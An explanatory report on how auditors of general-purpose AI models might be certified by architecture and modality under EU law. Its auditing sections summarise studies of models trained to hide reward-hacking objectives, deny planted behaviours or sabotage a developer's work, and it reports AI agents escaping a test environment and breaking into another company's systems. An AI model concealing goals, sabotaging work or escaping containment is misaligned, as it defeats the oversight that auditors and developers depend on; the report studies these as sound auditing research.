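# Competence requirements for auditors of general-purpose AI models, by architecture and modality

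## General-purpose models, audits and the authorities that approve auditors

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series are the best-known kind. Because thousands of products can use the same model, governments and customers want someone competent, other than the developer, to check it. Public authorities can approve auditors for AI in general or separately for each kind of technology. The European Union has started to take the second approach. In July 2026 it adopted a list of technology codes that limits what each approved assessment body may assess. However, those codes apply to bodies that assess AI products, and the EU supervises the models inside the products through a separate process.

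### Models and systems

ChatGPT illustrates the difference between a model and a system. When OpenAI launched the chatbot in November 2022, it ran on a model called GPT-3.5. OpenAI has since replaced that model with newer ones but kept the product's name. The model computes the replies. The system is what people use, and it includes the chat window, the instructions OpenAI gives the model before the user types anything (the system prompt), the safety filters, and tools such as web search.

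The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is not always clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews laws, standards and academic papers and finds that definitions of "AI model" are sparse and often derive from definitions of "AI system". For present-day neural networks, it proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts.

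Sun and colleagues then sorted the parts of a typical chatbot. They counted the weights as part of the model, along with any small trained adapter attached to adjust it. They placed the system prompt, the database from which the chatbot looks up documents, and the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the output is, outside the model. Filters are harder to classify, because some consist of hand-written rules and others are trained classifiers with their own parameters. Sun and colleagues allowed that a trained filter might count as part of the model, but elsewhere treated output filters as system components. Since a system may contain several models, the simplest reading is probably that a trained filter is a second, smaller model in the same system.

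The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar distinction. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For this reason, AI agents, which take actions over many steps, usually count as systems. The European Commission describes a typical agent as a system that contains at least one general-purpose model.

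An authority that addresses only a service can leave a problem in the underlying model unresolved. In 2023, the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, citing the way OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5. It lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures for users. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy changed the service, but the disputed data may have remained embedded in the model.

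An auditor who tests ChatGPT through its web page tests the model and its safety filters together. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the request, and a company that licenses the model without the filter may get a different answer. Developers' documents do not always separate the model from its filters. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI moved from "model cards" to "system cards" with GPT-4, and Anthropic with Claude 3.7, whereas Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filtering at product level.

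*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Those qualities are hard to measure, so the Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. A model that produces only protein sequences does not meet this indicator, however much computing power its training used. It could still meet the legal definition if it were general enough, since the Commission does not treat the indicator as an absolute rule.

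The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market or society. The model's provider, the company that places it on the market, then has extra duties.

### Audits, evaluations and conformity assessments

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might ask a model several hundred chemistry questions and record the share it answers correctly, or try to persuade it to comply with requests it normally refuses and count how often this works. Providers of models with systemic risk must run their own evaluations, using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. These evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

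An audit is an independent assessment of a model, system or developer against stated criteria that ends in a reasoned conclusion. Evaluation results are one source of evidence; an auditor may also read training records, interview staff or inspect security. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that would give real help to someone making a chemical weapon. A score of 40% on a chemistry test is not enough to determine whether the developer kept its promise. The auditor has to judge whether the questions measured the relevant ability and whether the testers tried hard enough to bring it out, which is called elicitation. The auditor also has to confirm that the version tested was the version released and determine what result would count as a breach.

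The AI Act's list of definitions does not include "audit", and people use the word loosely. A document called an audit may contain little more than test scores.

"Conformity assessment", by contrast, has a precise legal meaning. It is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements for such systems. A system can be high-risk because it is one of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring, education or biometric identification. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures that follow from each classification. Jacobs, Kuch and their two colleagues work at DAkkS, the German accreditation body, but write in their own names. A provider can put a system that is not high-risk on the market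 without a conformity assessment.

Even high-risk systems often have no outside assessor. In education, employment and most of the other uses on the Act's list, the provider checks its own system. For biometric systems, however, the provider may choose between checking its own work and using an outside body only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the common specifications that can stand in for them. Otherwise, an outside body is generally compulsory. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own legislation, which does not always require an outside assessor either. In the July 2026 law that amended the Act, recital 20 preserves the manufacturer's option to rely on harmonised standards where product law offers it (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

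A company that checks its own recruitment software carries out a conformity assessment but not an audit, because nobody independent takes part. An independent team that spends months testing a language model for dangerous abilities may well be carrying out an audit, but its work is not a conformity assessment, however thorough it is.

### Architecture and modality

An architecture is the internal design by which a model turns inputs into outputs. People often use the word for a family of designs, such as the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate the parts of an input to one another. Sun and colleagues use it more strictly in their definition of a model, to mean the complete specification of the operations and connections through which one particular set of weights produces an output.

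A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, audio, video, robot actions or biological sequences. A model can have several, and its input and output modalities can differ. For example, a speech recogniser takes in audio and produces text.

Architecture and modality vary independently. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and the Mamba language models, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, both read and write text, but their architectures differ. Llama 3 is a transformer and uses attention to look back over the earlier text each time it produces the next piece. Mamba has no attention and instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, which it updates as it reads. ESM-2, which Meta's researchers introduced in 2022, is a transformer like Llama 3, but it works on the amino-acid sequences of proteins, which most people who can judge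 a chatbot's answers could not interpret.

EU law also treats architecture and modality separately. Developers must give certain documentation to companies that build on their models, and the European Commission's *Annex 12* lists "the architecture and number of parameters" as one item and the modality and format of inputs and outputs as another.

### Who approves whom in the European Union

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes enforcement of the Act as a hybrid system that member states and the European Commission share. Anyone who wants to assess AI therefore faces two separate chains of authority.

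One chain of approval is national. The European Commission's *Article 28* requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority, which sets up the procedures for assessing, designating and monitoring the organisations that carry out conformity assessments for others. A member state may leave the assessing and monitoring to its national accreditation body. Each country has one such body, a public non-profit authority that attests that testing and certification organisations are competent; in Germany it is DAkkS. An organisation becomes a notified body once the notifying authority has designated it and notified the Commission and the other member states.

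The Act partly separates notifying authorities from the bodies they approve. The authorities may not offer conformity assessments or commercial consultancy, and the officials who assess an applicant may not decide on its notification. Notified bodies have closer ties to the companies they assess, since they are typically private organisations under contract to those providers. Jacobs and colleagues note that several scholars have criticised this arrangement.

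Under recital 43 of the 2026 amending law, a notified body may carry out only activities that relate to the categories and types of AI system in its designation. The technology codes specify those categories and types.

The other chain starts at the Commission. activeMind.legal's *Article 88* gives it exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it entrusts this work to its AI Office. The European Commission's *Recital 162* gives the reason that centralising expertise lets the EU make the best use of it. The AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have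 a model withdrawn from the market. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts, who are subject to separate rules, to do so.

Notified bodies assess high-risk AI systems, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. No notifying authority currently certifies anyone to audit a general-purpose model as such, because notifying authorities can designate organisations only for conformity assessment, and the Act provides for no conformity assessment of a model. A firm can still audit a model without a designation if the developer agrees.

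The two chains meet at one point, because the 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The exceptions in the European Commission's *Article 75* include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT under this rule because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model.

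If OpenAI adapted ChatGPT into a product that identifies people by their faces, and the product needed an outside conformity assessment, the Commission would be responsible for the assessment but would have to entrust it to a notified body. The notified body would act on the Commission's behalf, and OpenAI would pay it directly. The body would examine the product against the requirements for high-risk systems, and its certificate would not cover other uses of the same model.

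If an unrelated company built the same product on OpenAI's model, national authorities would normally supervise the product, and the AI Office would supervise only the model. If a national authority could not finish its investigation because it lacked information about the model, it could ask the AI Office for help, and the AI Office would have 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant.

The chains also follow different timetables. The AI Office's powers over models already apply, but the 2026 amendments postponed the requirements that notified bodies will check. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

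### The argument for certifying auditors by technology

The EU's legislators explained in recital 43 why they wanted codes for types of technology as well as for types of product. They wanted the list to ensure that every notified body has full command of the kinds of system that it assesses. If that reasoning is sound for systems, it might hold for general-purpose models too, where no such certification exists. The case for approving auditors technology by technology, in either setting, rests on four premises:

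1. Audit results depend on competence, that is, on a demonstrated ability to apply knowledge and skill so that the audit reaches a sound result. If any careful professional with the same checklist would reach the same conclusion, certification would add cost and little else.
2. Competence is partly specific to architecture and modality. If skill carried over freely from one kind of model to another, a single general certificate would be enough.
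3. Authorities can verify competence at that level of detail. A certificate for, say, speech models is worth having only if whoever issues it can tell a competent auditor of speech models from an incompetent one.
4. Enough competent people exist, or can be trained. Otherwise narrow certificates would leave some technologies with no approved auditor at all.

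## What auditor competence is and how far it decides the result of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". ERA's *Competence*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, takes this definition from ISO 9000:2015, which covers quality management, and lists the same wording from ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015, the standard for bodies that certify management systems. Under this definition, someone who has read every paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions) but has never made one work has knowledge but not competence.

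An auditor is meant to reach a correct conclusion. Finding many faults therefore does not prove competence, and an auditor who reports a dangerous ability in a harmless model has also failed. BSI's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the British edition of the standard ISO 19011, covers audits of management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run something such as quality control. It can also be used for other kinds of audit if its users consider what specific competence those audits need.

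According to a note in ISO 9000, demonstrated competence is sometimes called "qualification". In ordinary use, though, a qualification is a credential, such as a degree or certificate. It is evidence of competence, but it can be out of date or cover the wrong subject. For example, a 2019 certificate in auditing information security is little evidence that its holder can test an AI agent.

Competence also differs from independence. ISO 19011 lists independence among the principles of auditing and covers competence in a separate chapter. The engineer who built a model may know better than anyone how to make it fail, but cannot audit it independently. An accounting firm with no ties to the developer may be fully independent but have nobody who can run the tests.

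Access is what the developer lets an auditor see and do. A researcher who is expert at reading a model's internal computations cannot use that expertise through a chat window. If such a researcher misses a flaw, the cause may be limited access rather than a lack of competence.

### People, teams and organisations

ISO 19011 gives separate guidance on the competence of auditors, team leaders and the people who manage audit programmes. A team can know more than any one of its members, but only if they combine what they know. For example, a chemist may see that a model's answer contains a working synthesis route, while an engineer knows that the safety filter was off during that test. They need both facts to judge what the answer means for the released product.

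An organisation needs further abilities, such as choosing the right team, keeping its skills current and checking its work before anyone signs the report. It also has to supply computers and secure storage. If its only speech specialist resigns, it immediately loses part of its competence, even though its certificates stay the same.

EU law already allows auditors of very large online platforms and search engines to pool their competence. The Digital Services Act requires these services to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) allows their providers to hire one auditing organisation, several, or a consortium, and these can bring in subcontractors. Each must individually meet the requirements on independence, objectivity and professional ethics, but they need to meet the requirement for expertise only jointly. The audit report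 should state who was responsible for which part.

The same approach would make it easier to audit a general-purpose model that handles text, speech and protein sequences, since no single person or firm would have to master all three, but somebody would still have to notice which expert was missing. The European Commission gives a similar reason for requiring expertise, saying that it enables auditors to know which information to ask for and to challenge information that seems inconsistent.

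A weakness of the platform rule is that the audited company itself checks whether auditors are competent before hiring them, and it may prefer a less thorough auditor. It may rely on evidence such as certifications, practical experience or scientific publications.

### Skills that every audit needs

AI auditors have no settled syllabus. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts AI auditing with financial auditing, which has established tools, metrics and expertise. Still, the work itself requires some skills whatever kind of model the auditor examines.

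One is experimental design, together with the statistics to interpret the results. If a model behaves well in 300 independent test runs, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves in less than about 1% of such runs. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of clean runs.) For a product that handles a million requests a day, 1% would be 10,000 failures. The auditor also has to ask whether the test runs resemble real use, because the calculation does not apply to real use if they don't. Under the Commission's regulation on platform audits, auditors are to justify their sample size and sampling method in the report.

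Elicitation matters most when the auditor can only send prompts and read replies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that sampling cannot efficiently cover everything a user might type, so the results depend on the techniques the evaluator chooses. Two evaluators with the same access may therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

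Auditors also need software engineering skills, particularly to audit agents. An agent works through a scaffold, code that feeds the model instructions, runs its tools and returns the results. Charnock and colleagues note that the scaffold can significantly change performance even when the underlying model stays the same. If a bug in the auditor's scaffold cuts off long outputs, the model will appear less capable than it is.

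Threat modelling means working out who might use the model to cause harm, what steps they would take, and at which step the model would make a difference. A technically sound test of hacking ability can still be irrelevant. For example, it might measure whether the model can find rare flaws that only a state agency would exploit, when the realistic danger is that the model helps ordinary criminals write convincing emails.

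Audit method covers planning and judgement. The Commission's regulation defines audit risk as the risk of reaching an incorrect conclusion and requires auditors to consider three sources of it. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct a misstatement in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses a misstatement. For applications based on large language models, the regulation advises auditors to assess the company's controls first and choose tests based on how strong those controls are. If the controls are weak, the auditor should combine several methods.

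Finally, someone on the team has to know the law. A tester can establish that a chatbot gives false information about voting, but whether that breaches a legal duty depends on how the duty is worded. Legal knowledge also helps an auditor work out what the developer must disclose and how to handle personal data found in the logs.

The remaining competence depends on the model. Its internal design determines which tools can examine it, and the kinds of data it handles determine who can judge its output. General and model-specific competence overlap in practice. For example, the formula for a confidence interval is the same for every model, but deciding what counts as an independent test run can require knowledge specific to the model.

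### Experiments with planted flaws

To test whether competence changes audit results, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. In an auditing game, they deliberately train a flaw into a model and ask auditors who do not know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue and conceal a "reward-hacking" objective, which means exploiting errors in the scoring used during training. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

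The result is limited evidence about the effect of skill, because the teams also differed in their access and tools. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the unsuccessful team could reach the model only through an API, an interface for sending it prompts, while the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data. Four teams are too few to separate the effects of skill, access and tools. Games with human participants are also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot play again.

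Later researchers partly solved that problem by replacing the human auditors with AI agents. One agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) scaled up the approach in *AuditBench*, planting 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, varying how they instilled the behaviour and how they trained the model to deny it.

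An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of a run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Giving it an extra technique, such as having the model continue raw text outside the chat format, made almost no difference. When a second AI model generated many varied prompts for the same technique and returned all the answers, the success rate rose to 58.0%.

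That comparison probably comes closest to measuring the value of good method, because the agent had the same access in both cases but used it better with the helper. Without the helper, the agent never tried raw-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. But the helper also increased the number of prompts, so some of the gain may come from the extra prompts.

Deeper access did not guarantee better results either. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) did worse on average than the best prompting tools, and sometimes worse than plain chat. In one case, the planted behaviour was to cheat on programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. A tool displayed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions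 about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool brings up the right evidence but the investigator does not reach the right conclusion.

The agent's success also depended on how the models had been trained. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained less strongly to deny it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly to deny the behaviour. An auditor's score on one set of planted flaws may therefore be a poor predictor of its score on another.

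These figures describe a fairly small AI model as auditor. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence about human auditors, although it tested only one. Anthropic's researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, with scores and summaries. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs among the five models.

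Bowman classified all five correctly. The agent's overall scores and report revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations in its individual summaries, but it lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations, including those the agent had rated as bizarre.

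Here the human and the agent had the same transcripts, so access cannot explain the difference. But the experiment does not show how a less experienced person would have done. The task was also easier than a real audit might be, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour or to notice when someone was testing them. The researchers add that the automated agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the comparison models had been as well behaved as Anthropic's released models.

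In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 auditors to provoke failures in a shopping chatbot, both without help and with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With the agents' help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with few changes, which is a concern if the human is supposed to catch the agents' mistakes. Every participant worked under both conditions, so the study measures the effect of the tools, not of training or experience.

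Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Researchers usually add them through short, narrow extra training, which can leave traces that make the flaws easier to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses such games to evaluate interpretability tools, says it is unclear whether a tool's measured benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Access, data and computing power

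The main objection to the first premise is that resources decide the outcome. If so, a regulator would do better to secure access for auditors than to certify their skills. More skill would not have removed the limits on an investigation that Goyal and colleagues recount. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from the evaluation organisation METR carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

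Goyal and colleagues varied three resources together, access, data and compute, and recorded the quality of the audit result for each combination to measure how much each resource contributes. Access is how much of the audited model's internal computation the auditor can see, data is the number of queries, and compute is the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network trained to give the audit's answer from whatever information is available. Where two combinations give equal quality, an auditor can substitute one resource for another.

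They applied this method to three tasks. The first was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person with features x, A is the group, and E is an average. For this task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so anyone who can collect enough outputs can estimate it.

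The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored this with AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation of honest from manipulated answers. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however much data or compute it had. Access to the numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and two of the three hidden layers added 0.06 and 0.05.

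In the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More training data could partly replace this access. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92. With both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.98.

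These results confirm that access can set a hard limit, as it did in the second task. They do not show that access matters more than skill, because the study did not vary skill. For each combination of resources, the researchers tried several probe designs or training runs and reported the best one. They call this result a lower bound because another method might do better with the same resources. Their auditor was also a trained network with a fixed question, whereas a human auditor must first decide what to ask.

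One finding suggests that skill matters more as resources grow. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new types. On one new type, the results for two of the models were no better than guessing. Extra data often made performance on new types slightly worse, plausibly because the detectors had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. An auditor who did not know to test for this could certify a model as honest using a detector that fails on new types of lie.

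Charnock and colleagues treat access as a policy question. They distinguish access to the model, information about it and the time available, and combine these into three levels. They relate the levels to the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define the term precisely.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
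|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts before release, including to versions without safety training; read the model's reasoning; switch safety filters off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; system prompt; safety measures; statements about internal test results | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also train the model further on their own data, change how it selects words, and see the probability of each output token and the filters' responses | Also settings used when the model runs, tool configurations and details of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days |
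| AL3 | Also read and change internal activations, train the model towards an objective of their own design and examine the filters directly | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 sufficient for minor updates and low-risk models, and recommend AL2 for large jumps in capability. AL3 suits cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluators who had tried access this deep on a closed model. Actual evaluations often fell short even of AL1. For example, the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

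Goyal and colleagues find that data can partly make up for missing access, at least in some tasks, but Charnock and colleagues doubt that one form of access can replace another, because some flaws are very hard to find from outside. For example, an evaluator could send prompts for months without finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Both can be right, because a fairness gap, unlike a backdoor, shows up in ordinary outputs.

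Evaluators also need more skill at each higher level. Almost anyone can send prompts, but few people can design a training objective that brings out a hidden ability, or tell a meaningful pattern in the activations from noise. AuditBench's agent did no better with several of its internal tools than without them. A regulator that guaranteed AL3 to every auditor would probably gain little from auditors who could not use it.

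The evidence therefore supports a limited form of the first premise. An auditor can find only the flaws that their access allows, and competence affects how many of those they find. The size of that effect among human auditors is unknown. Measuring it would require randomly assigning auditors of different skill to the same models, with the same access, tools and time, which none of these experiments did.

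### Evidence from older kinds of audit

Researchers have studied specialist knowledge for longer in financial auditing, including through experiments that resemble auditing games. Vincent Owhoso, William Messier and John Lynch (2002) planted errors in audit files and gave the files to auditors who specialised in banking or health care. The auditors detected errors more effectively in their own industry than in the other. All were trained accountants, so the difference came from industry-specific knowledge beyond their shared training.

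Research on real audits is less conclusive. Earlier studies had found better financial reporting among companies whose audit firms specialised in their industry. When Miguel Minutti-Meza (2013) compared these companies with similar ones, particularly in size, that had non-specialist auditors, most of the difference disappeared. The special

firms' clients may already have had better accounts. However, researchers usually define a specialist as a firm with a large market share in an industry, which is a poor measure of what the people on a particular audit know.

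Factory inspections provide evidence about individual auditors. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to global brands. More highly trained auditors reported more violations. So did auditors who were not paid by the supplier, which suggests that a competent auditor may still report too little if the audited company pays. The researchers could count only reported violations, because the true number at each factory was unknown.

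## How a model's architecture changes what an auditor must know

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by Owhoso, Messier and Lynch with AI auditors, using familiar and unfamiliar architectures in place of industries. The evidence is indirect and comes from researchers who have applied the same test or tool to models of different designs and recorded whether it still worked.

Models often combine designs. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, has attention layers like a transformer's, recurrent layers like Mamba's, and a mixture of experts. Its auditor would need the skills for all three.

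### Dense transformers

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention draws information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In a dense transformer, the model uses all its layers' parameters for every token.

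Researchers developed most of today's auditing tools on this design. An auditor with enough access gets an exact probability for each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

If a model assigns an unusually high probability to the exact wording of an exam question, the question may have been in its training data, in which case its exam score is weak evidence of its ability.

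The auditor can also read attention maps, which show how strongly each token drew on each earlier one. Llama 3.3 70B, the dense model in which the AuditBench researchers planted flaws, has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, so it produces 5,120 maps for every text. The maps need careful reading, because *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) showed that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction in older text classifiers.

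Finally, the activations are always in the same place. The model runs layer 40 once for every token, so a probe trained to detect lies from that layer's output can be used on every token. Each of the other designs changes at least one of these conditions.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router. For each token, the router scores all the experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token.

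The word "expert" is misleading because an expert may not specialize in a subject. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, notes that the developers of Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model, found that its routing followed syntax more than subject matter. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model has a chemistry expert to inspect.

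A model's architecture changes one audit step, checking what the tests covered. Any prompt to a dense model runs all the layers' weights, although not in every way they could be used, while some weights in a mixture-of-experts model may never run during the audit.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is a convenient example, because each of its 48 layers has 128 experts and routes each token to 8 of them. The number of possible selections in one layer is

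C(128, 8) = 128! / (8! · 120!) = 1,429,702,652,400

or about 1.4 trillion. Suppose an auditor runs 2,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, a million tokens in all. Even if every token produced a different selection, the test would cover fewer than one in a million of the possibilities. No larger test set would fix this, so the auditor has to measure something smaller.

The natural unit of coverage is one expert in one layer, which gives 48 layers × 128 experts = 6,144 units. The auditor adds a few lines of code to each router to record which experts it picks, runs the test set and counts the tokens each expert handles. With even routing, each expert would handle 8/128 of the test set's one million tokens, or 62,500. Actual counts vary widely. If 5,900 of the 6,144 experts ran at least once, coverage is 96%.

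That figure is too generous, because an expert that ran for a single comma has hardly been tested. A stricter auditor might count only experts that ran in at least 30 different prompts. If 5,100 pass, coverage is 83%. Counting prompts is also safer than counting tokens, since tokens in the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Consider an expert that runs in only one in 10,000 of the prompts that users send. The chance that 2,000 randomly chosen prompts all miss it is

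(1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 82%

The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts to bring this down to 5%. It usually takes less work to search a large, varied collection of text for passages that activate the neglected experts, write new tests from those passages and measure again. The auditor could also check pairs of experts. Each layer has only 8,128 possible pairs and each token activates 28 of them, so a million tokens would activate each pair about 3,400 times on average.

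Expert coverage also depends on the text used to measure it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) plots the share of experts that models activate on five standard benchmarks, including ones for mathematics and programming. An auditor wouldn't learn much from good coverage on such benchmarks about how a model handles, say, medical questions in Thai. Developers usually train the router to spread work across experts, so few experts are rare across all text, but an expert that the auditor's tests rarely activate can still be used often in a product.

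At least one model, Mixtral, spreads its routing across many experts. It has 32 layers with 8 experts each, or 256 in all, and uses 2 per layer for each token. Siddiky recorded its routing for ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. On average, it took 151 experts to account for 80% of the routing on a harmless prompt and 154 on a harmful one. However, testing could miss far more experts in a model that picks 8 of 128 per layer than in one that picks 2 of 8.

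Siddiky also switched off the five experts that his analysis most associated with harmless prompts, to see whether the model would still refuse harmful ones. Refusals and other unhelpful answers fell from 24 to 14 out of 100. With five experts chosen by another method, they fell from 34 to 22. The unmodified model's results differed by 10 between the two experiments, so chance or inconsistent labelling could explain much of the drop. The study gives no good reason to think that a few experts control refusals.

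Counting whole experts may also be too coarse. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selects the neurons most relevant to a domain and finds that a minority of experts holds most of them, while many experts hold few or none. Selecting more neurons brought in more experts. An expert can therefore run during a test while its neurons that matter for another subject play little part.

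To identify the experts involved in refusals, an auditor should repeat the analysis on several samples of prompts. *SAFEx* (2025) does this for Mixtral, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a DeepSeek model, and keeps only the experts that rank near the top in every sample. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token, so the auditor needs to check coverage only for the routed experts. *SEAL* (2026) tests a safety defence on four models with shared experts, ranging from 14 to 35 billion parameters.

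This work requires someone who can add logging to a model's code and who understands sampling. It also requires access to the weights or a developer willing to run the logging for the auditor.

### State-space and hybrid models

In a state-space model such as Mamba, the fixed-size summary of the earlier text is the state. For each new token, each layer computes, in simplified form,

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ  and  yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

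Here xₜ is the layer's input for the current token, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. Aₜ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, Bₜ how much of the current token it adds to the state, and Cₜ what it reads out. In Mamba, all three depend on the current token, so an unimportant token can leave the state almost unchanged.

The largest of the original Mamba models has 2.8 billion parameters and 64 layers. Each layer's state holds 81,920 numbers, so the model's full state is about 5.2 million numbers, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. A transformer's memory, by contrast, grows with every token it processes.

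An auditor who wants to know which part of a document led to an answer has no attention map to consult. One substitute comes from writing out the recurrence in full:

yₜ = Σⱼ (Cₜ Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁ Bⱼ) xⱼ

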